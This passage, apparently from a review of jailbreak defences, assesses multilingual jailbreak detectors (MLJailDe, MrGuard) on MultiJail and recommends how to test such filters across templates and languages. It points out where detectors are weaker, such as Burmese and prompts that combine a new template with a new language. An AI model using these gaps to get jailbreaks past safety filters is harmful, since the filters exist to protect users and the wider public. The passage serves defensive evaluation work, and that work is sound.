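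Most of MLJailDe's improvement came from multilingual training data. When Jiang and colleagues trained it only on English data, it caught 35 of the 330 jailbreak prompts (10.6%). Since 30 of those 330 were in English, it must have missed nearly all the others. Adding translations, even without quality control, raised its F1 score to 96.7%.

The detector also worked in languages left out of its training. Jiang and colleagues left out one language at a time and tested the detector on it, and its F1 score averaged 97.1%. The lowest score was 87.7% in Burmese, where the detector missed five of 30 jailbreaks. The researchers suggest Burmese differs too much from the other languages, though Swahili is also unrelated to them and scored 98.3%. When the researchers left out six languages at once, the scores stayed above 95%.

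These results are strong, but the evaluation covers new languages more thoroughly than new templates. Jiang and colleagues split the English prompts at random, so the test jailbreaks may resemble ones in the training data. They also translated whole test prompts, whereas MultiJail's main experiment kept the template in English. Half the test prompts were jailbreaks, a far higher share than a public service would normally receive. Going by the five-run averages, the detector flags about 2% of harmless prompts. At that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the detector would flag about 20 harmless prompts for every jailbreak it caught.

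Another recent filter explains its decisions and generalises well to new languages. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores on MultiJail of 97.41% in the languages the filter was trained on and 96.15% in others. These scores are for the plain requests, so they don't show how well the filter handles the role-play template.

### What to test together

A safety evaluation should run the same requests in all four conditions, before and after adding a defence. Results for the fourth condition can't be inferred from the other three, as self-checking on GPT-4o shows. The evaluation should also use more than one template, and it should cover more than one language because the same check worked much better in Telugu than in Bengali.

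The evaluation also needs harmless requests in the same templates and languages as the harmful ones, as in Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment. MultiJail contains only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

To test generalisation, developers should hold out requests, templates and languages from training, and include test prompts where both the template and the language are new. A defence that handles a new template in English and a familiar template in a new language may still fail when both are new. Thirty jailbreaks per language are too few to measure this well, because one missed prompt changes the detection rate by more than three percentage points.
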